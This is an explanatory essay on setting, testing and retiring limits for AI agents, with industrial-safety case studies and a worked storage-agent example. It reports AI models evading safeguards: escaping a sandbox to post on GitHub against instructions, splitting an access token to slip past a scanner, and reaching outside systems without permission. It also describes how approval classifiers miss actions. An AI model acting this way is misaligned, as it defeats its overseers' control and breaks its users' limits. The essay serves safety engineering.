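Reducing the number of prompts didn't help Yan's participants block more of the unwanted actions. In one group, a model handled eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the user. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the group that saw all 18 actions.

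A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were then asked about the unwanted actions, they approved two-thirds. The group that was asked about every action allowed 40% of the same actions. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison, but the "ask" rules clearly gave little protection.

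Asking people less often may matter more over a long day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that asking more often can make a system less safe. To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, if people catch 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired, they will catch more by reviewing only the riskiest commands, as long as those include at least 30% of the dangerous ones and are few enough to keep people fresh.

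Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, with a model grading the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These users had their own work at stake, but they also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks.

### How Claude Code's classifier works

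In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

The classifier's fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. The slower second stage uses reasoning to review only the actions that the filter flagged. It can reduce false blocks by releasing harmless actions, but it can't catch dangerous ones that the filter let through, and it adds misses if it releases a dangerous action by mistake. This is why it cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17% in Anthropic's tests.

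The classifier isn't given the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also isn't given tool results, which protects it from instructions hidden in a web page but means it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. The classifier did worse on dangerous actions when the engineers included the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when they withheld the user's messages as well as the explanations and tool results, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

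An agent can usually recover from a false block with one retry, because it receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer method. The rule that stops the agent after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, is close to a true alarm, because something is abnormal and a person has to act. At a false block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to get 20 false blocks. It could get three in a row much sooner by retrying a harmless action that the classifier wrongly blocks each time.

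### Vague requests and missing rules

The classifier does much worse when a request's limits are unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files. The classifier missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

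*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to find out why. It tested newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each of which has a model that approves or blocks actions. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checkers could not have applied them.

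Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request. For example, one statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and a particular component. They had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
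| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter threshold usually reduces misses but increases false blocks, but here both fell. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the statements from the same rules they used to mark the answers, while a real user may forget a rule or state it badly. Still, when the agents repeated all the tasks with the statements included, none tried to exceed its scope in 384 runs.

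Using a stronger model did not remove the need for clear rules. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one. But the model refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The storage agent's owner should therefore list the environments, departments and kinds of volume the agent may touch, and have the host enforce every limit it can check. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

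### Five prompts for the storage agent

Suppose the storage agent normally labels volumes for deletion after 100 days, but can delete one immediately when an employee asks. Its host currently prompts the owner for approval in five situations. The monthly counts are invented.

| Approval request | Times a month | Possible harm if she approves it unread | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up when a program last read a volume | 1,200 | None | Allow without asking |
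| Label a volume for delayed deletion | 60 | About $250 to restore it | Allow within the cap and notify the volume's creator |
| Delete a volume under a legal hold | 2 | Loss of evidence | Block |
| Delete a volume immediately | 6 | Up to $5,000 | Ask the person responsible for the data |
| Continue after an unusually fast series of deletions | 1 | Up to $5,000 for each further deletion | Stop the agent, then alert the owner |

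The lookups fail the validity test because they are routine and change nothing. They also account for 1,200 of the 1,269 prompts, so removing those prompts does the most to preserve the owner's attention.

Labelling a volume can cause harm, but the owner usually doesn't know whether another department needs it. The volume's creator is more likely to know and has 100 days to object, so an email is enough. The host also allows no more than 200 volumes in this delay at a time.

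The cloud provider's access controls should block any request to delete a volume under a legal hold, because the answer is always no and a person has nothing to decide. If the hold is out of date, the legal department can remove it without involving the agent.

Immediate deletion should remain a prompt, because it is permanent and the right answer depends on what someone knows about the data. The owner records how it should work:

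- The prompt goes to the person responsible for the data, and shows the volume's name, when a program last read it and whether another copy exists.
- To approve the deletion, that person types the volume's name.
- The agent waits, and the host treats two days without an answer as a refusal.

A deletion that someone has confirmed in this way doesn't count toward the ten unchecked ones.

The last prompt fails because the agent can pass the cap within seconds if it keeps deleting while it waits for an answer. The owner instead has the host stop the agent after three immediate deletions in ten minutes and then sound an alarm. Stopping at three limits the loss to $15,000. A normal month has six such deletions, so three in ten minutes is clearly unusual and may mean that somebody is approving them without reading the prompts. The owner checks the three volumes before she restarts the agent. She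 handles this alarm before any waiting deletion request because data may already be gone.

About seven interruptions a month remain. Before the owner switches to the new rules, she should run them against the previous month's log, as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests for plant alarms. If she caught a harmful action in that log only because of a prompt the new rules remove, she needs another safeguard against that action.

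She should also check whether people still read the prompt that remains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see if reviewers catch them. Once a month, the host could show someone a test request to delete a volume that is clearly in use, and leave the volume in place even if they approve. If people keep approving these requests, the owner should stop offering immediate deletion and apply the 100-day delay to every volume.

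## What must be redone when the model, tools or tasks change?

A change to an agent voids any evidence that depended on the part that changed. For example, a new model version voids the record of clean runs but not a cap set for the worst case. A broader credential can void that cap. Chemical plants review changes before making them. This is harder with AI agents, because a new model can arrive before anyone has finished testing the last one. Limits also shift through small exceptions that nobody thinks of as changes.

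### How plants manage change

The US management-of-change requirement covers every change to a hazardous process except a "replacement in kind", which the eCFR defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A steel valve can therefore be replaced with a new one of the same type without review, but not with a brass one.

OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* defines change broadly to include new production rates, raw materials, experiments, revised computer programs and altered alarms. Running the process outside its established limits also requires review and approval, even if the equipment is unchanged.

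The employer must consider the technical basis of a change, its safety effects, which operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. For a minor change that everyone understands, OSHA suggests that one authorised person with a checklist may be enough. A complex change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

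According to OSHA, temporary changes have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody controls them. Employers should therefore set a time limit for each change and confirm afterwards that the equipment and procedures are back to their original state.

If a modification is large enough to alter the written safety information, the employer must also carry out a review before restarting. In it, the employer confirms that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and every operator has been trained.

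### What each change to an agent voids

A new model version is not a replacement in kind, even if it has a similar name and a higher benchmark score. A valve can be replaced in kind because its specification covers the properties that the plant relies on, but no specification covers how a model will behave in every situation. Replacing an expiring access key with one that has the same permissions would be a replacement in kind.

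The table applies this to the storage agent.

| Change | What it voids | What the owner should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The count of clean deletions, and the miss rates of monitors tested on the old version | Replay past cases, then release the version in stages |
| New prompt | The clean count for every task the new wording affects | Replay past failures and harmless cases |
| New tool | The list of ways a command can do harm | Repeat the hazard analysis and try each route to a deletion on an empty volume |
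| Broader credential | The largest possible loss from one action | Recalculate the cap |
| New data source | Tests of whether false or hostile text can mislead the agent | Repeat the tests with the new source |
| New user group | The assumption that future requests resemble past ones | Sample the group's requests and count its mistakes separately |
| Higher volume | The permitted failure rate, the alarm settings and the reviewers' workload | Redo the arithmetic |

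The cap of ten unchecked permanent deletions can stay the same when the model changes, because it already assumes that all ten are wrong. If the number of deletions rises, the agent's measured failure rate may still be accurate, but it is then too high for the budget. A budget of ten wrong deletions a month allows a failure rate of 0.33% at 3,000 deletions a month, but only 0.1% at 10,000.

Some changes happen without the owner doing anything. A supplier may add functions to a tool, or the finance department may start a job that reads its data once a year. The host can detect changes to the tool by recording the model version, prompt, tool descriptions and permissions for every run. If any of them differs from what the owner approved, the host returns to the strict starting limits. It can't detect departments' plans, so someone has to ask about them regularly.

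Software can also enforce the end date of a temporary change. If the agent needs access to a data centre that closes on 30 June, the owner can issue a credential that expires that day. Before any restart, she can check that the provider still refuses to delete an empty volume with a legal-hold label, that the stop rule works and that she can restore the previous version.

### Models that arrive faster than the evidence

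If employees check 100 of the storage agent's proposed deletions a day, the owner gets the 3,000 clean results she needs in 30 days. If she instead waits to see whether anyone reclaims each volume during the 100-day delay, the last results arrive after 130 days.

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). An owner who adopted all four would have had about 12 days with each, on average. In that time she could collect 1,200 results. Even if none were failures, a failure rate of 0.25% would still be plausible, which is two and a half times the rate her budget allows at 10,000 deletions a month.

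She doesn't have to adopt every release. On Artificial Analysis's index, the November model scored 61, one point more than its predecessor, and cost $6.44 per task instead of $7.76. Even if a deletion cost as much as one of those tasks, switching would save about $4,000 on 3,000 deletions, less than the $5,000 that a single wrong permanent deletion can cost. Skipping some releases is therefore the cheapest remedy, but it only postpones the problem because providers eventually withdraw old versions.

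### Testing a new version on old cases

When a new version arrives, the owner can replay the situations in which earlier versions failed. This shows whether known failures come back, but not whether the new version fails in new ways.

Replay can do more for the storage agent, because whether anyone needed a volume doesn't depend on which model proposed deleting it. The owner can give the new version the list of volumes from a past date, with only the information available then. She already knows the result for any volume it picks that employees have confirmed as unused. She only needs new checks for picks that the old version left alone. If there are 100 of those among 3,000 picks, the checking takes one day instead of 30.

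She should run the replay several times, because a model may decide differently on the same input. She should also keep adding new cases, so that a bad version doesn't pass by luck after many attempts on the same set.

Another option is to run the new version without authority to act. Both versions receive the same live requests, but the host executes only the old version's actions and records what the new one would have done. This works well for single decisions, such as whether to label a volume. It is less informative for long tasks, because once the new version proposes a different step, the rest of the task still follows from the old version's actions. The new version also never encounters a block on its own actions, so the owner can't see how it would respond to one.

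The new version needs some real authority for that. The owner could let it make two of the ten unchecked deletions and leave eight to the old version. The most she could lose stays at $50,000, of which the new version could account for at most $10,000. She can raise its share as results come in, and return to the old version if they are bad.

### Counting part of the old record

An owner can also carry over some of the evidence about the previous version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* criticises the usual choice between reusing all of the old evidence and discarding it, and gives it a partial weight instead. A simplified version for the storage agent adapts the rule of three:

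**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ (new clean runs + weight × old clean runs)**

If the owner gives her 3,000 old clean deletions a weight of one half, she needs 1,500 new ones, which take 15 days. With a weight of 0.2, she needs 2,400, which take 24 days. The paper's own method is more cautious because it produces a bound that holds for a range of starting beliefs about the system.

The weight is hard to choose because the old record can't show how closely the new version resembles the old one. Some related methods assume the system is no worse after the change than before. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes one for a replacement system or a new environment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes others for self-driving cars, including one that also uses any earlier confidence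 that the software has no faults.

It is risky to assume that a new version of an AI model will be no worse than the last, because being better at its work can also make it more likely to get past a limit.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work by itself for very long periods, and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed.

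In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. The sandbox had seemed secure partly because earlier models had given up instead of trying this hard to get out.

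In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program ran. A check that looked at each action separately could have missed this.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

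OpenAI then replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged all the misses low-severity. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It had deliberately made the safeguards strict at first, and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often.

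This is good evidence for staged release, because the failures were found while few people had access and the company was watching. The replay is weaker evidence, because OpenAI gives no counts and acknowledges that the rebuilt environments were imperfect. It also acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same action, so a replay without trouble may only mean that the model didn't misbehave that time. One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it happened to time out.

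OpenAI later applied the staged approach to training. In August 2026, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

### Drift towards the boundary

Management of change works only if someone notices the change. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explained how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone deciding on a major change.

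In his model, people have some freedom in how they do their work, within three boundaries, which are the points where the business fails, the workload becomes unacceptable and the work stops being safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, so both move away from the boundaries they can feel and towards the safety boundary. People learn which shortcuts save effort from small daily variations in how they work.

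Extra safeguards can hide this movement, because nothing visible happens if one fails while the others hold. Whether one person's shortcut is safe may also depend on what another department has done. Rasmussen analysed the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, where separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers and schedules had together created the conditions for the accident.

Rasmussen's model is based largely on studies of accidents, which can't show how many organisations under the same pressures stay safe. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation shows that his explanation is coherent, but not how common such drift is.

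The storage agent's 100-day delay could drift in this way, because its owner pays rent on every volume during the delay and so has a reason to shorten it. Suppose a program reads certain volumes every 92 days, and each year the agent wrongly labels five of them, each at a random point between two reads. A volume is lost if the delay ends before the next read.

| Delay | Chance of losing each volume | Chance of a year without a loss |
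|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0% | 100% |
| 90 days | 2% | 90% |
| 80 days | 13% | 50% |
| 60 days | 35% | 12% |

At 90 days she has already crossed the boundary, but she will probably see nothing wrong for a year. She may then conclude that 90 days is safe and try 80.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose monitoring safeguards as well as accidents. In their example, the operator of an aircraft that taxis by itself might loosen its limits to free the runway sooner, and the added risk would go unnoticed as long as no accident happened. They give each safeguard its own indicator, made up of a count, a threshold and the number of operations over which to measure it. The storage agent's owner could count the volumes that employees reclaim in the last ten days of the delay, all of which would have been lost if the delay had been 90 days.

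### The startups before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot (52-metre) tower for three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed through the relief system and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The written procedure told operators to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet. Its level gauge couldn't measure anything above about 9 feet. For CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), investigators examined computer records of the unit's 19 startups since April 2000, including the last one:

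| What happened | Startups (of 19) |
|---|---|
| The liquid rose above the gauge's range | 15 |
| It stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| The pressure exceeded its alarm setting | 14 |
| Both level and pressure stayed within their limits | 1 |

The liquid level exceeded the high alarm setting 65 times, for more than 50 hours in total, but set off the low alarm only nine times. Operators kept the level high because they knew that too little liquid could damage the furnace. They were not aware that too much was also dangerous.

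Nobody investigated any of the 18 earlier startups. BP's policy required a management-of-change review before anyone altered the startup procedure or deliberately ran the unit outside its safe limits. But managers let operators change or skip steps without this review, and every year they certified the outdated procedure as current.

By the day of the explosion, running the tower above the gauge's range was normal. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the gauge showed 7.9 feet while the liquid was at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had also failed to sound.

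Managers could have seen the pattern in the computer records at any time, but engineers and supervisors told CSB investigators that they didn't know about it. An agent's owner should therefore have someone review every time the agent exceeds a limit and every override of one, whether or not it caused harm.

### Broad permissions in Claude Code

Users of coding agents also loosen limits a little at a time. In Claude Code, a user who is tired of permission prompts can write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created at least one allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

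Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing any command that runs code in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so the second kind of rule allows nearly as much as the first. If these percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they refer only to users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all active users have a broad rule.

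The growth doesn't prove that users became less careful. The share can rise even if each user rarely adds a rule, because rules stay in the settings until someone deletes them. But this also loosens limits over time, since an exception a user makes for today's task still applies to next year's tasks and model.

Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip its classifier. It doesn't delete these rules, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Giving each broad rule an expiry date would limit how many accumulate.

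### When rules are only ever added

Limits can also become too strict when an owner adds a rule after each failure and never removes one. If each of 20 rules wrongly blocks 0.5% of actions, independently of the others, together they wrongly block almost 10%.

Rasmussen points out that people who write rules usually consider one task at a time, while workers handle several at once. As a result, almost nobody follows every rule to the letter, and civil servants can go on strike by doing so. He also warns that excessive safety margins are likely to erode unpredictably under pressure, so operating close to a known boundary may be safer. According to Anthropic, approval prompts at the payroll company Gusto were pushing engineers to bypass permission checks entirely until Gusto adopted auto mode.

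Owners therefore need a way to retire limits. Denney and Pai include deciding which safeguards can legitimately be relaxed among the requirements for managing drift, but their paper concentrates on measuring how the risk has changed. For an agent, the review could go like this:

1. Look up which harm led to the limit, and check whether it is still possible.
2. Find out what else now prevents that harm, and who could change it.
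3. Sort the actions that the limit has blocked into harmful and harmless ones.
4. If a mistake would be reversible, have the host record what the limit would block, without blocking it, for a fixed period.
5. Remove the limit through the same review as any other change, and keep the original failure as a test for future versions.

Suppose the storage agent's owner once banned Friday deletions because they were permanent and nobody was at work over the weekend to notice a mistake. Employees now have 100 days to object, so the ban only delays work, and she can remove it.

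The second step guards against two teams each removing a safeguard because they rely on the other's. The owner might stop requiring the finance department's approval because backups exist, while the backup team stops copying old finance volumes because deleting them requires approval. The record for each limit should therefore list the other safeguards it depends on, and a change to any of them should trigger a new review.

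A limit that hasn't blocked anything for a year may still be necessary. If a hazard arises once every three years on average, there is a 72% chance that it won't arise in a given year. The number of blocks alone therefore can't justify removing a limit. The owner also needs to know that the hazard is gone or that something else prevents it.

ISA warns that even a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, or if nobody enforces the rules on managing change. It recommends measuring the system's performance frequently and holding recurring audits, which also check whether practices such as management of change are effective. An agent's owner can build part of this checking into the limits. Any exception that loosens a limit should expire automatically unless someone renews it. The limits should have review dates too, but stay in force until someone decides to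 remove them.

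## When is it acceptable to find a limit by letting things go wrong?

An owner can reasonably find a limit by trial and error if she can tolerate the worst mistake, can undo it, will notice it quickly, and isn't putting people at risk without their agreement. The system must also stay the same long enough for her to use what she learns. File edits under version control usually meet these conditions. The storage agent comes close to meeting them only because of its 100-day delay, and frontier models with internet access meet almost none of them.

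### The case for making mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that people usually become safer by taking risks and learning from their errors. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes its opening contrast between "trial and error" and "trial without error". Under trial without error, nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will be harmless. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience (recovering from errors and coming out better prepared) to anticipation (trying to predict and prevent dangers).

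Part of his argument is that nobody can foresee every danger, so the fewer things people try, the more errors stay hidden and uncorrected. He also argues that people who have coped with many small problems are better prepared for an unfamiliar one.

Wildavsky also argued that prevention does harm. In his example, summarised by the website Contemporary Thinkers, a ban on a chemical with very low toxicity and a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace it with one that people know much less about. Rules that require everyone to follow the "safest" known practice can also stop people from finding a safer one. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, from CEI, a think tank that shares his suspicion of regulation, Wildavsky wanted every safety rule, at a minimum, to save more people than it kills.

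Suppressing a risk in one place may also just move it somewhere else, as when approval prompts drive engineers to switch off permission checks.

Wildavsky held to this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days later, he wrote that such accidents show that risk is part of life. He doubted that so many risks could have grown so quickly, and thought people's rising fear had more to do with the people than with the dangers.

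But he thought society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the problems they couldn't recover from. They thought this was partly a matter of perception, since a society that has lost confidence in its institutions may see any error as catastrophic.

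### When one error is too many

In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators can't learn by trial and error because they can't contain the errors. The further an error could spread, the less willing people are to learn about it by making it, so an organisation may know least about its most damaging potential failures.

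Weick proposed imagination, simulations, stories and other people's experience as substitutes for trial and error. A controller who hears a colleague describe a near-collision can learn from it without having one. Weick also pointed out that reliable operation is hard to see. People constantly make adjustments to keep things from going wrong, and an observer who sees nothing happen may conclude that the adjustments are unnecessary. T2 Laboratories' long run of uneventful batches was misleading in a similar way.

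These substitutes probably work best where the equipment changes slowly. Stories about how last year's AI model behaved may be a poor guide to this year's.

### Strict at first, looser later

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse looked for a middle course by asking why several dangerous technologies, including toxic chemicals and nuclear power, had not yet caused the feared disasters in the United States. Part of their answer was a strategy of starting with strict precautions, deliberately testing the hazard, and revising the precautions as evidence came in.

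Genetic engineering is the clearest example. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health banned the most worrying kinds and required researchers to do others in sealed laboratories or with weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. Researchers then tested a deliberately bad case by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the rules in stages over the following years.

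This is trial and error with a limit on how much harm an error can do. It avoids Weick's problem because the test takes place where a bad result can't spread, and it avoids Wildavsky's because the precautions can be temporary. But the feared hazard turned out to be small, so we can't tell from this example how well the strategy works when the hazard is real and competitors have a strong reason not to wait.

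Wildavsky, Weick, and Morone and Woodhouse all accept that people can learn from some errors and that others are too harmful to risk. They differ mainly on what to assume before the evidence is in. Wildavsky would usually let people try something and rely on them to recover if it goes wrong, while Morone and Woodhouse would treat a plausible catastrophe as real until tests suggested otherwise. For an AI agent, the question is whether an untested action belongs inside the operating envelope.

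### Five conditions

The debate suggests five things to ask about an agent before deciding how to set a limit.

| Condition | Trial and error is reasonable if | Work the limit out first if |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | The owner can absorb it | It could ruin the company or kill someone |
| Reversibility | Someone can restore the earlier state | The harm is permanent |
| Feedback | Mistakes show up soon and have a clear cause | They show up months later, or never |
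| Who bears the harm | The people who chose the risk | Outsiders who had no say |
| Stability | The lesson will still apply to the next run | The system changes before the results arrive |

The worst loss comes first because the other conditions can't make up for one that is too large. If the first mistake destroys the company, it can't use the feedback, however fast and clear.

Wildavsky's test doesn't settle who should bear the harm. A practice could save more people than it kills and still put all the danger on one group. Most people injured in the T2 explosion worked for neighbouring businesses, which gained nothing from T2's experiments.

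If the worst loss is affordable, the owner can also compare the cost of mistakes with the cost of preventing them. Checking every action in advance is worthwhile if:

**failure rate × loss per failure > cost of one check**

This assumes that the check catches every failure, which makes checking look better than it is. The formula also relies on averages, so an owner shouldn't use it to justify a small chance of ruin.

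### File edits under version control

Version control software keeps earlier versions of a project's files, so if a coding agent makes a bad edit, a developer can see exactly what changed and undo it. She usually finds out quickly, because the program stops working or a test fails, and she is the one who loses time.

Suppose it takes her 15 seconds to review an edit and five minutes to undo a bad one. By the formula, reviewing every edit in advance saves time only if more than 5% of them are bad. If the agent makes 10,000 edits and 1% are bad, repairs will take about 8 hours, while reviewing them all would take nearly 42. Wildavsky's argument is strongest here, because the precaution takes five times as long as repairing the errors.

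The developer can therefore start with loose limits on edits and tighten them as problems appear. If the agent keeps reformatting files she didn't ask it to touch, she can restrict it to the files named in the task. She has lost a few minutes and now has a rule based on how this agent behaves in her own project.

Version control can restore only what was saved to it. An agent can destroy a file that nobody had committed, or erase the shared history. It can also edit a settings file that a live system reads immediately, so the harm is done before anyone restores the old version. The developer should set limits on those actions before the first run.

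### The storage agent

Without its delay, the storage agent is a poor candidate for trial and error. A wrong deletion is permanent and may go unnoticed for months. The finance department would also bear the loss of its accounts, even though the owner chose the loss budget.

The 100-day delay raises the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. Suppose it costs $50 in staff time to phone around and find out whether anybody needs a volume. If deletion is permanent and a mistake costs $5,000, calling about every volume is worthwhile once more than 1% of the agent's choices are wrong. With the delay, a mistake costs about $250, so the calls are worthwhile only above 20%. In the month when employees reclaimed 12 of the 60 labelled volumes, the agent's error rate was exactly 20%, so phoning about all 60 would have cost about as much as the 12 mistakes.

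The owner can therefore let the agent make mistakes during the delay and learn from them which departments need to approve its choices. She can also test different wordings of the warning email to find one that people read.

She shouldn't find the length of the delay this way. If she shortens it until somebody loses data, a mistake that could have been reversed becomes permanent, and she learns that the delay was too short only after the data is gone. The same goes for legal holds and data that programs read once a year. For these, she can use Morone and Woodhouse's approach, which is to start with the strict limit, test it on volumes whose contents don't matter, and loosen it only if the results support that.

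Even with the delay, the departments bear part of the risk, so the owner should get their agreement first and leave out any that refuse. The delay also doesn't stop her results from going out of date whenever she adopts a new model.

### How OpenAI changed its limits in 2026

Tests of frontier models, a developer's most capable models, meet almost none of the conditions for finding limits through failure when the models can reach the internet. The harm can fall on outsiders, who may not notice it. A developer can't undo a data leak, and nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the loss. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in training or testing had reached the internet or other organisations' systems without permission. Both companies then tightened their limits.

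OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model it has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

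After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October. Condon reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the company expects to have to pause again as other problems emerge.

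In November, OpenAI set out its new limits in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company doesn't claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

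The limits are strictest during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the document, gives OpenAI's reasons. Models haven't finished their safety training then, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. Researchers also sometimes use far more agents at once than a customer would. Once employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's behaviour, classifiers and monitoring.

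OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, and didn't cover every run that involved tools. In August, it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. By November, it was monitoring all internal use of tools. This limit is expensive, since the company estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

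### How fast a stop has to be

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work.

日本時事新聞 reports that in the September incident, the monitor detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the alert was in the most serious class, the staff missed the August target by about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

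OpenAI has since described in *Control Room* a central system for stopping research work. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and the output also stops if the system itself goes down. If a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the work now pauses without waiting for a person to decide.

At one action a second, an agent takes 9,000 actions in two and a half hours and 35 in 35 seconds. But OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem, and at that speed they would take 350,000 actions before a 35-second stop took effect. Even with a fast stop, developers therefore still need to limit what each agent can reach.

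### How Anthropic changed its limits

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained closed pending manual review.

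Twelve days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own account shows that it too had found reasons to stop some training, though its pause was narrower than OpenAI's.

The company acknowledged that it had relied mostly on a single barrier, the configuration of the test environment. Cybersecurity tests must now run without internet access by default, and testers should check this before every evaluation. If a test needs a connection, Anthropic works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond what it was assigned.

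In its own tests, Anthropic also added a classifier that looks for attempts to leave the environment. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For attempts it recognises, this is better than a fast stop because the harmful action never happens. Anthropic hasn't said how often the classifier misses an attempt.

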